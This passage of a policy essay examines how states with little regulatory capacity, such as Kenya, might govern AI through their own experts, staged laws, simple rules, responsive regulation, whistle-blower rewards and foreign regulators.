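A defender can accept all this and say that the argument was only ever about catastrophic risks. That is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion much narrower. Most states could then do without a laboratory for testing frontier models, but they would still need bank, health and data regulators who understand the AI used in the sectors they oversee. The argument also depends on the United States and China being willing, as well as able, to act.

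### Giving every state some capacity of its own

The opposite view starts from whom regulators answer to:

1. Foreign regulators answer to their own governments and test for the risks that worry them.
2. Many harms depend on local languages, data and institutions.
3. A state with no experts can't tell when a foreign assessment has missed something.
4. So every state needs at least a few experts of its own.

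Researchers from Africa and South Asia have done much to support the first two steps. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that AI made by Western companies is often unfit for African problems, holds back local products, and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 people for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*. They found that the usual methods for making AI fair carry Western assumptions, for instance about how reliable the data are and which groups need protection; a test designed in California may leave out caste.

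Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar, and colleagues extend the concern to the most advanced systems in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024). These works make a good case that other countries' priorities will differ. They are less direct evidence that the government itself should have the missing knowledge, since universities or campaign groups could also have it.

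One objection is that testing chatbots costs money and takes engineers, who are scarce in poor countries, away from work such as improving the tax system. This isn't a decisive objection to a small team. Three engineers at $50,000 each would cost $150,000 a year, about 2 percent of the total spending of Kenya's data protection office. But poor countries couldn't afford a laboratory like Britain's.

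The worry that the government itself may be the danger is harder to answer. Technical staff who can examine a chatbot can also help to censor one, or run facial recognition for the police. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, suggests that the most effective human rights regulator in some countries is a campaign group, especially where the state preys on its own people. In such a country, it might be better to support independent testers at a university or abroad. The argument for local knowledge still applies there, but it shows only that the country needs experts, not that the state does.

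### What to do first

Most people who disagree about these arguments would accept some law that takes effect in stages. In the first year, for example, companies above a revenue threshold would register, name a local contact and report serious incidents. A duty to submit models for testing would begin only after the regulator had published a standard and hired, say, 20 technical staff.

This avoids the EPA's problem of having deadlines but too few people to meet them. However, opponents could easily stop the law by refusing to fund the 20 staff. A fallback would help. If the office isn't ready by a fixed date, developers would have to submit an assessment from an approved foreign body or pay for an outside audit that the government assigns. A developer that disliked the fallback would then have some reason to want the office funded.

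Donors can also choose whether to pay before or after a country shows results. Pritchett and colleagues criticize aid agencies for counting training sessions and laws passed, which encourages countries to copy the outward forms of institutions. They are interested in "Cash on Delivery", in which the donor and the country agree on a result, the country decides how to reach it, and the donor pays once a third party verifies it. For an AI regulator, the donor could pay for each incident investigation that outside experts judge competent. This rewards real work, but a government with no money would need some in advance to hire its first investigator.

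### Simple rules and borrowed strength

A weak regulator can also choose rules it is able to apply. Kar and colleagues recommend fitting a reform both to how strict the existing rule is and to how capable the state is. Pritchett and colleagues observe that professionals find this unattractive because they prefer the most modern law.

Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, developed the idea in a journal article published in 2006. A factory inspector in a poor country may be able to check that a dangerous machine has a guard but be less able to judge a safety case. Tax officials may be good at taxing land but bad at tracing profits that a multinational moves abroad. With AI, an official can likewise see whether a company has complied with a ban on face scanning in schools, or with a requirement to name a local representative or label synthetic video advertisements.

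Such rules are crude. A ban may stop a useful product, and a company can follow a simple rule exactly and still cause harm in some other way. Such rules also do little about dangerous abilities that only a specialist can detect.

Braithwaite's better-known proposal, "responsive regulation", requires more of officials. They treat their options as a pyramid, starting at the bottom by trying to persuade the company. If that fails, they impose penalties, and if penalties fail, they take away its licence. A regulator that can take away a licence should rarely have to, so it can save its few staff for the worst cases. But a poor country often can't go that far against a large corporation, so Braithwaite suggests that it bring in more allies at each step.

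Suppose a Kenyan official finds that a chatbot reveals people's medical details. The official first asks the developer to fix it, then involves consumer groups and journalists, and finally takes the evidence to the EU's AI Office, which can impose a fine large enough to matter to the developer. This costs little, and it might work when the flaw also affects Europeans. If the flaw appears only in Swahili, the EU has less reason to act. The official also needs contacts and good evidence. Braithwaite accepts that a regulator needs some minimum capacity to do this, and that developing countries often have fewer campaign groups to call on.

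Braithwaite also proposes paying insiders to help. In the United States, a whistle-blower can sue a company that defrauds the federal government. If the Justice Department takes over the case and wins, the whistle-blower gets 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. Such cases recovered more than $12 billion between 1986 and 2003. English kings used a similar method in the fourteenth century because they had so few officials.

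Giving insiders a share of the penalty could suit AI, where the developer's own engineers know the most, but it depends on large penalties. A quarter of New York's $1 million fine for a first violation is $250,000, much less than a top engineer can earn in a year. A quarter of Kenya's highest data protection fine is under $10,000. Few people would risk a career for that, so the method would work worst in the countries that most need a substitute for inspectors. It also needs courts that can handle the cases.

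Responsive regulation gives officials discretion, and Braithwaite calls it a "worrying strategy" in corrupt societies because officials can sell that discretion. A simple, fixed rule gives them less discretion to sell. Outside allies such as campaign groups reduce the danger because they can object when an official suddenly drops a case, but only if they know about the case.

### If capacity never arrives

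The outcome of each choice depends on an uncertain future, so it matters what each would leave a country with if its regulator never became stronger.

| Choice | What the country would be left with |
|---|---|
| Wait for capacity | No rule, and no illusion of having one |
| Pass the full law now | Costs for honest companies, false assurance, and powers that officials may abuse |
| Pass a staged law | The easy duties, plus whatever fallback replaces the hard ones |
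| Use simple rules only | Modest protection that gets more out of date |
| Rely on foreign regulators | Some protection against dangers that they also care about |

The harm the full law does when the government lacks the staff to carry it out depends heavily on the kind of rule. If ten developers each spend $200,000 a year on incident reports that nobody reads, they waste $2 million a year between them, but a later government can still use the reports. A licensing office that can't review models will either delay useful ones or officially endorse dangerous ones. A government that isn't sure it will ever have the staff therefore risks much less by passing a reporting duty than a licensing law.

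A law that doesn't work is also hard to repeal. Pritchett explains that companies would rather make their own deals than campaign for better rules, and that the law's supporters don't want it relaxed. Some leaders like having a strict law that they can enforce against their enemies and waive for their friends.

An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the law, but it would also make the agency's jobs less secure and give companies a reason to stall until the law lapsed. A scheduled review might do less damage. After three years, for example, outside examiners would check whether the regulator can do the work, and a simpler duty already written into the law would replace any that it can't handle.
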